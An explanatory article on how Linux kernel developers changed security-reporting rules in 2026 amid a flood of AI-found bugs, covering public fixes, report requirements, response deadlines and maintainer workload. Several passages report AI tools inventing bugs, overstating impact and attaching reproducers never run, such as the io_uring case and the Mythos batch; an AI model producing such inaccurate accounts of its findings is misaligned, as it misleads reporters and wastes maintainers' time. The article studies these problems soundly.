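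Copy Fail also shows the limits of the new rules. They would have treated the bug as public from the start because AI helped find it, so Lee would have posted the fix openly and kept the exploit private. That is close to what happened in the first four weeks. The harm came later, when the company published the exploit on its own site, which no rule about the kernel's mailing lists would have prevented.

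### Does a public fix give the bug away?

The main objection to the November procedure is that a patch shows where the fault is. A skilled reader can compare the code before and after the patch, see what the old version did wrong, and write an exploit while most machines are still vulnerable. Leaving the details out of the message slows this down, but the changed lines are still visible.

AI has made it much easier to find security fixes by reading patches. Torvalds gave the example of a blog post that explained a quiet fix within three hours. An attacker doesn't need to know which patch to read, because a model can check all of them. Version 6.19 contained 14,344 changes, so at an illustrative price of one dollar per change, the whole search would cost about $14,000. In 2008 it would have taken a skilled person months.

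The evidence from 2026 is thin and mixed. The three-hour figure measures how long somebody took to publish an analysis, not to mount an attack. For Dirty Frag, seven or eight days passed between Kim's patches and the third party's exploit. The fix for Copy Fail was public for about four weeks, and nobody seems to have noticed its importance until Theori announced it. But an attacker who noticed would have kept quiet, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody did. Kroah-Hartman's slides give an average of minus 7 days, but that doesn't measure how long it takes to work backwards from a fix.

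Defenders of the procedure argue, among other things, that under any procedure every fix becomes public before users get it. According to Rudra, a fix submitted privately skips the automatic tests and Sashiko's review, then goes to the public lists anyway. Testing it privately first would only delay the exposure.

This is true, but if distributions can prepare their updates during a private week, users are exposed for a shorter time after the fix appears. The answer works only if attackers already know about the bug, which is uncertain for a bug like Copy Fail, which went unfixed for nine years.

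A second answer is that important fixes are harder to spot among many others. Under the November text, reporters post fixes for trivial and dangerous AI-found bugs in the same way, without marking which are which. This gives some protection against a person reading the list, but little against a program that reads every patch.

The last answer is that more reviewers make a correct first fix more likely. A patch that only a few people have seen may be wrong, and a second patch then draws attention to the same code. This is the strongest of the three answers because it holds even if no attacker has found the bug yet, but nobody has measured how often private kernel fixes are faulty.

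The exposure matters less if users get the update quickly. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reported that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, moved to a two-week cycle for its stable updates in September 2026 because AI was finding so many bugs. If fixes become ready at random times, they wait a week on average for the next update, and nearly half of fixes wait longer than the seven or eight days it took someone to exploit Dirty Frag. Canonical could presumably send out an urgent fix sooner, but only if it knew the fix was urgent.

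### What the distributions want

Distributions would like advance warning of serious flaws. After Copy Fail, Solar Designer (2026), who helps run the linux-distros list at Openwall, asked the kernel developers in *CVE-2026-31431* to alert the list to the few flaws that matter most, about a week before full publication and never more than 14 days before. Solar Designer did not ask them to delay the fix itself.

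Kroah-Hartman had said that Copy Fail's CVE and severity score should have been enough warning. Solar Designer found in the records that the CVE team had scored 168 kernel CVEs on the same Saturday, 25 April. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10, and the others got between 7.1 and 9.8. A distribution that relied on the scores would have had no reason to handle Copy Fail first. Distributions also had only four days, including a weekend, before the exploit appeared.

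Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, refused the request. He wrote that the kernel teams may not notify anyone ahead of time, because they would then have to "tell everyone about everything". He said this is the only policy that the legal and governmental agencies have accepted. He repeated his decades-old advice that distributions update to the latest release.

He didn't name the agencies. The policy used to be less strict. An older version of the rules in the Linux kernel documentation let the security team help coordinate sensitive fixes with linux-distros, and noted that distributions generally wanted a few days for testing. When Shepherd complained that the current warning about linux-distros would put reporters off, he answered, "Great, that's the intention!" Apart from his legal objection, he thinks contacting the list causes more trouble than it is worth.

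Some reporters now agree with him that working with linux-distros is troublesome, but still see value in it. Solar Designer quoted a message from March in which the security company Qualys called its contact with linux-distros "clearly beneficial", since the distributions had tested the patches and prepared their updates in advance. But Qualys said it would in future coordinate only with the kernel's security team, because that team's policies and those of linux-distros had become so different.

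A reporter can still give distributions advance notice of a bug found without AI, because the kernel's rules leave that decision to the reporter once the maintainers have accepted a fix. Waiting until then can leave the distributions too little time to prepare. They heard about Dirty Frag on the day it became public. If Kim had told them on 30 April, their 14-day limit would have run until 14 May, and they would have had a week to prepare before the exploit appeared.

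AI-found bugs usually have no embargo, since the developers release fixes for public bugs immediately. A reporter could still post the fix openly and privately tell linux-distros that it closes a serious security hole. Openwall's exception for flaws handled by the kernel's security team already allows something similar. But the November rules keep the team out of many reports about AI-found bugs, so the exception, read strictly, might not cover those bugs.

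Such warnings would also have to be rare. Antipov (2026) reported in *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* that in early November 2026, OpenAI presented an experiment in which its AI found 948 kernel vulnerabilities that allowed local privilege escalation. That is more than 20 times the 44 reports that linux-distros received from January to July 2025 for all kinds of open-source software. If everyone who found such a bug sent a warning, the distributions would face the same problem as with the 168 scores: someone would have to choose the few that matter, and the kernel developers have made clear that they won't.

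## What must a report contain, and what happens if its sender does not answer?

Anyone who reports a security bug in the Linux kernel must say which versions it affects, describe the problem, supply a reproducer and list the conditions that trigger the bug. People who used AI must also keep the report short, claim only consequences they can verify, and test both the reproducer and a fix. Developers usually have further questions, and since November 2026, they will most likely drop a report if its sender does not answer within 7 days.

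### The four required items

Tarreau added the list of required items in April 2026. Each one saves the developers some work or a question to the reporter.

- The affected versions. Reporters must name an exact version or commit. The version number of a distribution's kernel is not enough, since distributions make their own changes and the maintainers can't tell from the number what code it contains. Reporters must also test a recent kernel, or at least check that the code hasn't changed since the version they used. Otherwise a developer has to find out whether somebody has already fixed the bug.
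- A description of the problem. It should include traces, the records the kernel prints when something goes wrong, and explain why the behaviour is a fault in the kernel. This spares developers from guessing what the sender objects to, which matters when some senders mistake normal behaviour for a vulnerability.
- A reproducer. It must include a way to see that the bug has happened, or developers can't tell whether a fix works. They accept source code and scripts but not compiled programs, which they couldn't read before running. Under the November rules, a reporter whose reproducer needs a large file, such as a file-system image, must send a script that generates it.
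- The conditions. The bug may depend on certain settings, permissions or timing, or on changes to the kernel's code. A developer who doesn't know this may run the reproducer on a differently configured machine, see nothing happen, and wrongly conclude that there is no bug.

The Linux kernel documentation also asks for three optional items: the suspected location of the bug, a tested fix, and any way for users to protect themselves until the bug is fixed. A proposed fix helps even if it is wrong, because it shows how the reporter understands the bug. If the maintainers accept the fix, the reporter gets credit for it as well as for the discovery.

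Bugs in different parts of the kernel need separate messages, because their maintainers won't work on them at the same time. Reporters may combine closely related bugs only if the same maintainers will fix them all in one commit.

The version rule is hard on ordinary users, most of whom run a distribution's kernel. Someone whose work computer crashes has to look up the official source code, or test another kernel, before the developers will read the report. But a large share of reports described bugs that were already fixed, and the reporter can usually check more easily than a small team with dozens of other reports.

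### Extra demands on AI-assisted reports

The requirements for AI-assisted reports are mostly about checking the findings. In the notes to his 3 May patch, Tarreau wrote that reports "submitted without manual verification" often lack context and speculate about impact. A report is usually good enough when the reporter has verified both the bug and the fix.

| Demand | Work it saves the developers |
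|---|---|
| Put a short summary first | Searching several pages for the file, the versions and the impact |
| Send plain text | Reading around formatting marks, which get worse each time someone quotes the message |
| Claim only verifiable consequences | Checking a list of imagined attacks |
| Test the reproducer | Trying to trigger a bug that may not exist |
| Propose a fix and test it | Writing a fix from scratch, or discovering that the proposed one fails |

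The demand for plain text is older than the others. Tarreau proposed stronger wording for it in November 2025 because AI-generated reports were arriving in what he called "gimmicky formats".

Testing the reproducer probably does the most to keep out false reports. A language model can describe an invented bug as fluently as a real one, but a program that crashes the kernel is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The documentation says that people should seriously question whether a report is valid if the reproducer fails or the AI tool can't produce one.

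A reproducer can still be misleading, for instance if it damages the kernel before demonstrating the supposed bug. That is one reason to list any changes to the kernel's code among the conditions.

The demand for a fix relies on AI tools being fairly good at writing code. Tarreau describes many of them as "better at writing code than evaluating it", which is also a reason to distrust their claims about impact. To test the fix, the reporter can run the reproducer on a kernel without the patch and then on one with it. If only the unpatched kernel crashes, the patch stops that crash. It may still be a bad fix, perhaps because it also blocks a legitimate use of the code, so a maintainer has to review it.

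### A poor report and a good one

Suppose that the driver for an invented network card, exnet, copies a name into memory without checking its length. A poor report might look like this:

```
# CRITICAL: Memory Corruption in Linux Networking
**Severity:** 9.8/10  **Affected:** latest mainline, Ubuntu
An attacker could gain root, escape containers, steal
credentials and take over entire cloud environments.
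**Proof of concept:** see exploit.zip
```

A good report of the same bug, sent privately to the maintainers, might read:

```
Any user can crash a machine that has an exnet network card.
Affected: 6.12 to 7.4-rc5.
Cause: exnet_set_name() in drivers/net/exnet.c copies a name
without checking its length. The crash trace is below.
Conditions: default settings, no special permissions.
Reproducer: crash.c, attached. It crashes 7.4-rc5 every time.
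Fix: on the public list as "exnet: check name length".
With the fix, crash.c no longer crashes 7.4-rc5.
```

A maintainer who receives the first report has to ask which file contains the bug, which versions the sender tested, and what is in the archive. With the second, the maintainer can start testing straight away.

The good report also claims less. A bug that writes past the end of a block of memory might let an attacker do more than crash the machine, but this reporter has only shown a crash. Sticking to verified facts can therefore make a bug seem less serious than it is. The risk is acceptable when the report goes to people who know the code, because they can recognise a dangerous kind of mistake without being told about cloud environments.

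### Instructions for the AI assistant

By September 2026, the documentation also contained instructions for the AI assistant itself. Before preparing a report, the assistant should:

1. Read the rules for security reports and the threat model.
2. Work on an up-to-date copy of the mainline and note the commit.
3. Verify that the bug is real.
4. Write a fix that compiles without warnings and passes the project's style checker.
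5. Commit the fix with a tag naming the change that introduced the bug.
6. Look up the maintainers with the kernel's script.

The assistant "MUST" then write a plain-text report with the four required items. The report has to start with a temporary section that contains the list of recipients and a reminder to check the reporter's e-mail program settings. The reporter deletes this section before sending.

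The assistant can look up the maintainers in seconds, so the security team does not have to. The reporter must also open and edit the report to remove the temporary section. If the section is still at the top when the report arrives, the maintainers can guess that nobody read the report before sending it.

These instructions are less strict about reproducers than the rest of the file. The opening list calls a reproducer absolutely necessary, while these instructions let the assistant supply "the reproducer or its status", so it can say that it has none. Admitting this is more useful than sending a program that doesn't work, but a reporter who follows only these instructions could send a report that doesn't meet the opening list's requirement.

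It isn't known how often AI tools follow these instructions. LinuxBot's forum copy of a Phoronix item, *Linux 7.0-rc7 Adding More Documentation For AI Tools To Send Better Security*, presented the April patches as guidance for AI agents as well as people. Kroah-Hartman later said that AI tools are good at following links. The rules are in the source tree that the tool searches, but someone who asks only for the worst bug in each file, as Carlini's script did, gives the tool no reason to read them.

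If most assistants come to follow the instructions, maintainers will learn less about a sender from a tidy report. Someone who spent a week studying a bug and someone who typed one sentence to an assistant could send reports that look much the same, and a maintainer might only be able to tell them apart by asking a question.

### Why developers need answers

Even when a report is complete, the security team and the maintainers "almost always" need more information, according to the documentation. They may ask the reporter to try another version, change a setting, or test a patch. Sometimes only the reporter can do this, for example if the bug appears only with a device the maintainer doesn't own.

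For this reason, before sending a report, reporters must make sure they will have time to explain their findings and run more tests. They also need a working e-mail address, because developers can't tell a reporter whose address doesn't work from one who has lost interest. The documentation suggests that reporters who are unsure whether their address works send the report to themselves first.

The developers wrote this down before the surge of 2026. On 14 August 2025, according to the change log (Linux kernel, 2026), Tarreau wrote a patch to "clarify the expected collaboration" with reporters. Some reports had no explanation, some came unchecked from an AI tool, and sometimes it was hard to talk to "an invisible reporter belonging to an opaque team". He called such cases rare but said they had been increasing for years. AI was only part of the problem, since a large company's security team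 can also be hard to reach.

That patch almost certainly added the sentence saying that developers may abandon a report if its sender doesn't respond promptly. The sentence was in the file by early April 2026. The log lists only two other changes to the file between August and April, one to the order of paragraphs and one about plain text, and no earlier entry concerns cooperation with reporters.

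On the same day in August, the patch that reordered the paragraphs moved the security list's address below the requirements, so that people were more likely to read the requirements before they found out where to write.

### What low priority means in practice

According to press coverage of the Minneapolis keynote, the project gives low priority to drive-by reports, whose senders don't answer questions. This seems to mean that maintainers work on other reports first and return to these if they have time, which may never happen because several new reports arrive every day.

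There is no public evidence that the project identifies drive-by reports automatically, although some coverage suggested it does. A tool for this would be hard to build, because a report becomes a drive-by report only after its sender has been asked a question and hasn't answered. Software could count the days since the question or estimate from the text how likely the sender is to reply, but it couldn't determine when the report arrives that the sender won't answer.

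Sashiko, the patch reviewer that Torvalds named, has nothing to review when a bug report comes without a patch. When there is a patch, it may help maintainers spot senders who don't answer, because its reviews often include questions. Since November, reporters have had to post their fixes for AI-found bugs publicly, where Sashiko can comment on them. If the sender ignores those comments, a maintainer can see this before spending time on the report. The maintainer would still decide whether to put the report aside.

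### The 7-day limit and the first report

The 7-day limit for answers may not be strict. Goodtech says unanswered reports are dropped automatically after that, but Rudra writes that they will "most likely" be dropped, which suggests that the developers still decide each case.

Unlike the 7-day embargo, which starts once a fix is finished, this limit starts when the sender is asked a question, so it can expire before anyone has written a fix.

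If the developers do not reply within a week, the reporter can resend the report in plain text without attachments, copying the security team and noting that it is a second attempt. The rules are stricter for reporters, whose reports are dropped if they do not answer, than for maintainers, who only get a reminder. This is reasonable when a few maintainers have to handle mail from many reporters.

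Newcomers must also send their first report on its own and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. Rudra writes that those who don't may get no reply.

This rule keeps people from repeating the same mistake. Suppose someone runs an AI tool on 20 drivers and leaves the version out of every report. Without the rule, the developers would have to ask for it 20 times instead of once. Reporters do send many bugs. In the discussion of the spring patches, Tarreau mentioned people on their fifth or tenth submission.

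A sender's first report is also a good time to correct them. Kroah-Hartman joked in the same discussion that the security team had become good at pushing back on foolish reports, and Tarreau added that some maintainers find their first one stressful.

The following example shows how the two rules work together. Emil, a first-time reporter, has found three bugs.

- On 1 December he sends one report to the maintainers, copies in the security team, and holds back the other two.
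- On 3 December a maintainer asks whether the bug also appears with a certain setting turned off. Emil has until 10 December to answer.
- If he answers on 5 December and the maintainer confirms that the report is in good shape, he can send the others.
- If he hasn't answered by 10 December, the developers will probably drop the report. They also won't have heard about the other two bugs.
- If nobody had replied to him at all, he could have sent the first report again on 8 December.

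If one of the bugs Emil held back is dangerous, the restriction could leave it unreported for a week or more because a maintainer is busy. A newcomer with several findings should therefore send the most serious one first.

### The io_uring report of May 2026

An exchange on the public oss-security list in early May shows how hard it can be to tell whether a sender is not answering. On 3 May a reporter wrote that a function in io_uring, a part of the kernel that lets programs read and write data with fewer separate requests, could write past the end of a block of memory. He said an April commit had fixed the bug, and he asked for a CVE because the fix had not reached the stable kernels.

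Pavel Begunkov, a kernel developer who knows this code, replied the next day. He asked which kernel version the reporter had used and whether the problem appeared without the modules attached to the report. A module is code that an administrator can load into a running kernel.

On 7 May, Solar Designer, who had only skimmed the report, complained of a trend in which "someone sends AI-generated report and doesn't communicate", and added that such reports aren't necessarily useless but are harder to handle.

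The reporter had in fact replied, but he had dropped everyone in copy from his answer. Begunkov (2026) explained this in *CVE request* on 8 May, adding that he hadn't noticed it himself. Solar Designer complained only three days after the question, so even under the November rule the reporter would have had four days left to answer.

The reporter's reply did not convince Begunkov, who wrote that the reproducer "couldn't ever work" and that he was sure the reporter had never run it. Begunkov had asked a colleague to try it anyway, and it failed as expected. The original version of the reproducer had begun by loading a broken module into the kernel, so any failure after that was not evidence of a bug in io_uring.

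A blog post, apparently by the same person, also described how to exploit the supposed bug. Another kernel developer, Jens Axboe, noticed that one step needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN. An attacker who already has this permission gains little from a bug that is supposed to make them administrator. Begunkov thought the post looked like an AI hallucination and objected to publishing details before the developers had finished investigating.

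At least four people spent time on this report. The reporter could have saved them most of that time by running his reproducer on an unmodified kernel. Tarreau's requirement that people test reproducers from AI tools took effect a week later, on 15 May. Under the April rules, reporters were already supposed to give the conditions for reproducing a bug, including any changes to the kernel's code, but those rules covered reports to the kernel developers, not messages to oss-security.

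This sender answered and his report was still wrong, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge reports by whether the sender answers. The case also shows that a sender can seem not to have replied because a name is missing from the Cc field. That matters more now that a week without a reply can end a report.

### Could a dropped report describe a real bug?

A sender who does not answer may well have found a real bug. By March 2026 most reports to the security list were correct, according to a comment by Tarreau that Willison quoted, and someone who runs an AI tool without understanding the result can be right by luck. If the developers drop a correct report, the bug stays in the kernel.

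Maintainers can have good reason to put aside a report whose sender doesn't answer questions, even if the report is probably correct. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of reports describe real bugs, whether or not their senders answer, and that a report takes a maintainer one hour if the sender answers and four hours if not. In 20 hours, the maintainer could deal with 20 reports of the first kind and fix 16 bugs, or with 5 of the second kind and fix 4.

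The calculation wrongly treats all bugs as equally important. A clear report of a hole that gives any user full control of the machine is worth four hours of work. The rule's wording lets developers keep working on a report after the deadline if it looks serious. This is easier when the sender has supplied all the required items, because the developers have fewer questions to ask.

Tarreau's count from early May suggests that most bugs on the security list had no second finder within days, so a dropped report might be the only one for some time. This weakens the argument that a report can be dropped because somebody else will soon report the same bug.

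If the sender stops answering, what happens next depends on whether they used AI. A sender who used AI and followed the November rules has already posted a fix to a public list, so any developer can test it and finish the work. If the sender found the bug without AI and reported it privately, only the sender and the recipients know about it. The recipients can write a fix themselves or bring in people they trust. But they have promised not to publish the report without the sender's permission, which they are unlikely to get from someone who has stopped answering e-mail.

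## Did the changes relieve the security list?

The changes probably relieved the security list a little, though nobody has published figures showing this. Since May 2026, experienced reporters have been able to leave the list off many of their reports, so the team should be getting a smaller share of all reports. But people kept finding more bugs, and in November many senders still hadn't read the rules. Much of the work that left the security team went to maintainers, who were also getting more AI-generated patches.

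### How the changes were meant to help

Tarreau's rule on copying the security list changed in steps. In early April he told reporters to write to the maintainers and always copy the security team. On 26 April he proposed dropping the copy for reports that go to larger groups of maintainers. He kept it for small groups because a message to one or two people can end up in a spam filter or arrive while they are on holiday. A week later he added that newcomers should copy the team on their first few reports.

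Under the May rules, reporters had to copy in the security team if their message had two or fewer recipients. Those writing to larger groups could stop copying in the team after their first few reports, unless they wanted specific help, such as with a message unanswered for a week. The November revision let them stop after their first report and any corrected version of it.

When a reporter doesn't copy the security team on a report, the team avoids the replies as well as the report, because developers usually reply to everyone on the original e-mail. If a report leads to six replies, the team receives seven fewer messages.

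In his patch of 3 May, Tarreau wrote that the aim was to reduce "the volume from prolific reporters", so the effect depends on who sends the reports. Suppose people send 50 reports in a week, about as many as the team was getting in the spring. If ten come from newcomers and half of the other 40 concern code with one or two maintainers, the team receives 30 instead of 50. If the number of reports doubles and the mix stays the same, the team receives 60, more than before the rule, even though the rule is working as intended. If all the reports came from newcomers, the rule would make no difference.

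AI tools probably worsen the mix of reports the team receives. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, the tools let people with no kernel experience find bugs, many of them in obscure driver code. Such drivers often have only one or two maintainers, so reports about them still go to the list.

Public handling was meant to reduce duplicate reports. Since November, only the fix and a neutral description are public, so a second finder has to recognise the bug from someone else's patch. Searching the mailing list's archive for the faulty file's name would often be enough to find that patch. A finder who doesn't search may post a second fix, but the maintainer can reply with a link to the first, and a third finder can read that reply.

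Asking reporters to include a fix was meant to save the team from requesting one later, and it also helps to filter out false reports. In a talk on 11 August, summarised in Samuel's *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (2026), Kroah-Hartman said that even the best models invent a quarter to a third of the bugs they report, and that developers ask for a fix to weed these out. This filter is far from perfect, because a tool that has invented a bug can also write a fix for it. At Kernel Recipes, a kernel developers' conference in Paris in September, he advised his audience to assume that half of all patches written by language models are wrong, and to ask how the sender tested them. Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026) reports this advice from LWN's account of the talk. When a report includes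 a fix, the security team doesn't have to ask for one, but the maintainer has to check the fix as well as the bug.

The table shows who does each task.

| Task | Early 2026 | Under the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Find the maintainers and write to them | Security team | Reporter |
| Check whether the bug is already fixed | Security team | Reporter, or the maintainers if the reporter doesn't |
| Recognise duplicates | Security team and maintainers | Maintainers, or a reporter who searches the public lists |
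| Decide whether the bug needs secrecy | Security team | Reporter, with the team's help in unclear cases |
| Write a first fix | Maintainers, or the reporter if the team asked | Reporter |
| Review the fix | Maintainers | Maintainers, with help from public reviewers and automatic tests |
| Guide newcomers and follow up lost reports | Security team | Security team |

The changes shift tasks from the security team, mostly to the reporter. If the reporter doesn't do them, a maintainer has to, or the security team still has to if the report goes to the list.

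### The security list since May

The latest count of reports to the list seems to be Tarreau's March figure of 5 to 10 a day, which Willison quoted. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) repeated the March figure in September.

According to Samuel's summary, Kroah-Hartman said in August that developers were receiving significantly more vulnerability reports than before, and that very similar ones often arrived at almost the same time. He gave no numbers. "Before" may mean before AI tools became common, so this isn't evidence that reports to the list increased over the summer, but it suggests that duplicates were still frequent three months after the project began treating AI-found bugs as public.

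Kroah-Hartman's slides for his August talks list funding for a full-time developer to work on the security list, alongside the rule changes. If the team is coping better than it was in May, this developer may be part of the reason. The funding suggests that in August the team did not expect the written rules to be enough.

The clearest evidence about the list after May is Tarreau's remark in November, reported by Rudra, that a fair number of senders had plainly never read its rules. The improvements of April and May had no effect on these senders. Removing the list's address from the patch submission guide and the networking documentation should reduce mail from people who found it there. It won't reduce mail from people who find the address in old copies of those documents on other websites, or who get it from an AI tool that learned it from such a copy.

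It is too early to tell whether the November revision has helped. Rudra expects its effect to become clear after a few more releases. Releases come every two to three months, so that would be some time in 2027.

### What the rules could save

An example from Kernel Recipes shows how much work reporters could save the developers by following the rules. Kroah-Hartman had obtained the raw data behind a claim that Anthropic's model Mythos had found 79 vulnerabilities in the kernel. The model had worked from old bug fixes, looking for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. Rupture Brief Tech gives the results:

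- 24 reports had no detail beyond a crash.
- 15 described real bugs that developers had already fixed.
- 14 did not describe bugs.
- 3 relied on made-up data.
- 26 described real bugs that still needed attention, but six of these were duplicates.

These numbers add up to 82, which Kroah-Hartman blamed on the models' poor arithmetic. Of the 20 different bugs that needed attention, ten were outside the threat model, including seven that required a crafted file-system image, which left ten fixes. A post from Kernel Recipes (2026) gave the talk's main point as "DON'T PANIC" and equated the ten fixes with one hour of kernel development, since the project merges a little over ten changes an hour.

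The comparison is reassuring about the number of serious bugs, but it leaves out the time spent reading the other reports. If reporters had followed the rules, testing a reproducer and checking the current kernel version before sending anything would have removed or completed up to 56 of the 82 entries (68%). The threat model would have directed another ten away from the private list.

Most of the entries failed for reasons the sender could have discovered. But it is unclear whether anyone sent this batch to the security list, so it can't be used to estimate what the list receives. The batch may also be atypical, since Tarreau found in March that most reports to the list were correct.

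### CVEs, bug fixes and patches

Figures for CVEs, bug fixes and patches are easier to find, but none of them measures how many reports the security list receives. A bug can get a CVE whether its finder reported it privately or publicly. Many bug fixes come from developers who found the bugs themselves, and patches also include new features. All three numbers could rise even if the list received fewer reports.

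| Measure | Earlier level | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the security list | 5–10 a day in early 2026 | No published count |
| CVEs fixed per release | About 500 up to version 6.19, about 1,000 in 7.0 | More than 1,500 in 7.2 |
| Bug fixes | Total for 2025 | Three times as many in 2026 |
| All changes to the kernel | 78,209 in 2025 | 40% more in 2026 |

The 2026 figures for fixes and changes include the months before the May rules.

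The September news stories about record numbers of vulnerabilities were based on Kroah-Hartman's chart of the CVEs fixed in each release. The figure of nearly 2,000 in the headlines was a projection for version 7.3. Many of the bugs are old, so a rise in fixes doesn't mean that developers are introducing more bugs. TechSpot reported that the vast majority were low priority or affected obsolete drivers and features.

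Rupture Brief Tech reported that the project was fixing 33 CVEs a day by the time of Kroah-Hartman's September talk. That rate comes to about 2,080 over a nine-week release cycle, so the projection was reasonable.

The increase over 2025 is harder to measure. On 30 November Kroah-Hartman published a table with 9,787 CVEs for 2026 so far and 2,667 for the whole of 2025. That is about 205 a week compared with 51, a fourfold increase. But in the slides for *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, Kroah-Hartman gave the 2025 rate as 100 a week, which would make the increase about twofold. The table may count CVEs by the year in their numbers, which can differ from the year the team assigned them.

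Bug fixes have clearly increased also. According to the blog Hyrax, the developer Tony Luck noted on 3 August that 29% of non-merge changes in the 7.2 cycle carried a "Fixes:" tag, a new high. On 8 December Kroah-Hartman posted a slide comparing 2026 with 2025. Phoronix reported that it showed bug fixes up 200% and security fixes up 500%, or three and six times as many. Rupture Brief Tech points out that he did not define a security fix. He can't have meant just fixes with a CVE, because neither of his 2025 CVE figures gives a sixfold increase.

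The number of patches is the least useful guide to whether the changes relieved the security list. In August Torvalds thought 7.2-rc6 was the biggest sixth release candidate in years by number of commits. A week later he called the size of the next candidate the new normal and attributed many of its fixes to AI review tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). In September TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* counted 615 commits from 292 contributors in 7.3-rc2. Torvalds found nothing odd in the commits and didn't explain why there were so many.

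Some of the growth is unrelated to security or AI-found bugs. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026), the first release candidate for version 7.4 was the largest in the kernel's history, but much of its size came from Coccinelle, a tool that automatically makes the same change in many files. The second was large partly because Torvalds had been too busy to include some code in the first.

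### More work for maintainers

Networking maintainers seem to have had the hardest time. In the abstract for a conference talk in July, Kroah-Hartman wrote that networking was "taking the brunt of the abuse", with a flood of supposed security reports. He asked the networking developers what the security team could do to reduce their workload.

Networking has several senior maintainers, so experienced reporters can often write to them without copying in the security list. This reduces the mail to the list but not the maintainers' work. Tarreau had justified the change by saying that most groups of maintainers could handle reports without the team's help. They could probably follow the procedure on their own, but the number of reports was a separate problem.

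By the end of August, the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed." He was writing about patches, although the Tom's Hardware headline presents this as a complaint about CVEs. He estimated that AI was behind a third to a half of the 648 patches prepared for the next version of the networking code, and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications.

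Some of these patches may result from the new demand for a fix with every AI-assisted report. Someone who would once have sent the security team a weak report may now send the networking maintainers a weak patch. Nobody has counted how many of Kicinski's patches began this way. The security rules can't account for the clean-ups and clarifications, because those don't fix bugs.

Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, announced in November that he would mostly limit his reviews to the parts of the kernel he maintains. He blamed the volume of AI-generated patch series, which had grown from one a week to half of what he saw in review, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). When a reviewer steps back, other maintainers have to check more patches themselves.

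Melotti (2026) wrote in the description of an October conference session, *Linux CVEs, vulnerability management and agentic security workflows*, that AI models were flooding maintainers with "increasingly better vulnerability reports". Better reports take less time to understand, but a maintainer still has to review a fix for each real bug.

Automatic review might take over part of this work. Sashiko produced more than 170,000 reviews of patches in its first six months. In a test with 1,000 bugs that human reviewers had missed, it caught just over half, although it sometimes reports bugs that don't exist. According to Rupture Brief Tech, which draws on LWN's coverage, it has also found about 5,000 bugs in code surrounding the patches, which are in a separate database that nobody has time to maintain. Sending them all to the security list at the spring's rate of 5 to 10 a day would take about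 500 to 1,000 days.

### Has the flood peaked?

In November some news stories suggested that the worst might be over. They were based on Torvalds's 8 November announcement of 7.4-rc2. He wrote that various AI fixes had driven much of the work and that from now on "we can just take it for granted". He also passed on a claim by Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs in a restricted environment. Starovoitov had said that BPF fixes were now coming in faster than new reports.

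Torvalds wrote that this "sounds lovely if true". He said most other areas probably hadn't reached that point, but the situation might be starting to improve.

Even if Starovoitov is right, BPF developers may be getting as many reports as ever. For example, if they receive 20 reports a week and fix 25 bugs, the backlog shrinks by five, but they still have 20 new reports to read. They may also have more patches to review while they clear the backlog, so the headlines about a peak in the "patch flood" went further than Torvalds did.

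The phrase "AI fixes" is also ambiguous, because it can mean fixes that an AI tool wrote or fixes for bugs that it found. Linuxiac notes that Torvalds did not identify which patches came from AI. TechRadar described the August fixes as the work of people responding to bugs found by AI review tools. AI-assisted fixing was clearly common by November, but we can't tell from Torvalds's remarks how many of the fixes AI had written.

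### What the rules did not cause

Better bug-finding tools probably caused the rise in CVEs. The new rules did not, since the count had already doubled with version 7.0, a month before Torvalds merged the May patches. Companies with different procedures also saw a similar increase. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and 974 in September, and Oracle fixed 1,449 in one month, according to The Register's report quoted by Slashdot.

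There is also no evidence that the rules caused the progress in BPF. AI tools that help developers write fixes faster would explain it just as well.

If the security team later reports that its list has become quieter, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. The team gained maintainers early in the year, new instructions in April and May, and funding for a full-time developer by August. The number of reports also depends on how many bugs people are finding. The share of reports that the team still has to forward would be a better test, because the rules were designed to reduce forwarding. Nobody seems to have updated Tarreau's April estimate that forwarding took 80% of the team's effort.

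### Old drivers and faster updates

Some developers have dealt with the reports by removing the affected code. Earlier in 2026, kernel maintainers removed a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, a largely obsolete way of sending data over telephone lines. TechSpot reports that this code contained dozens of CVEs. According to Rudra, Kroah-Hartman also removed vme_user, a driver for a type of connection found mainly in older industrial computers, in response to bugs that people had found with language models.

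Removing a driver spares its maintainer from reading reports about it, fixing it and reviewing other people's fixes. It also helps the security team, whose list receives reports about rarely used drivers because they tend to have few maintainers. But people who still use the hardware have to stay on an older kernel or maintain the driver themselves, and older kernels that include the driver still have its bugs. The new reporting rules did not require these removals, which were a response to the reports.

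Distributions have also had to speed up. Canonical attributed Ubuntu's two-week update cycle to both AI and the kernel project's practice of assigning CVEs broadly. It was therefore not reacting to the rules for the security list.

Canonical also aims to protect users before an update is ready. According to the announcement quoted by Slashdot, it wants to offer a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public, or general advice on securing the system if there is no workaround. The kernel's November rules could make this harder, because Canonical first has to notice that a public patch fixes a security flaw.
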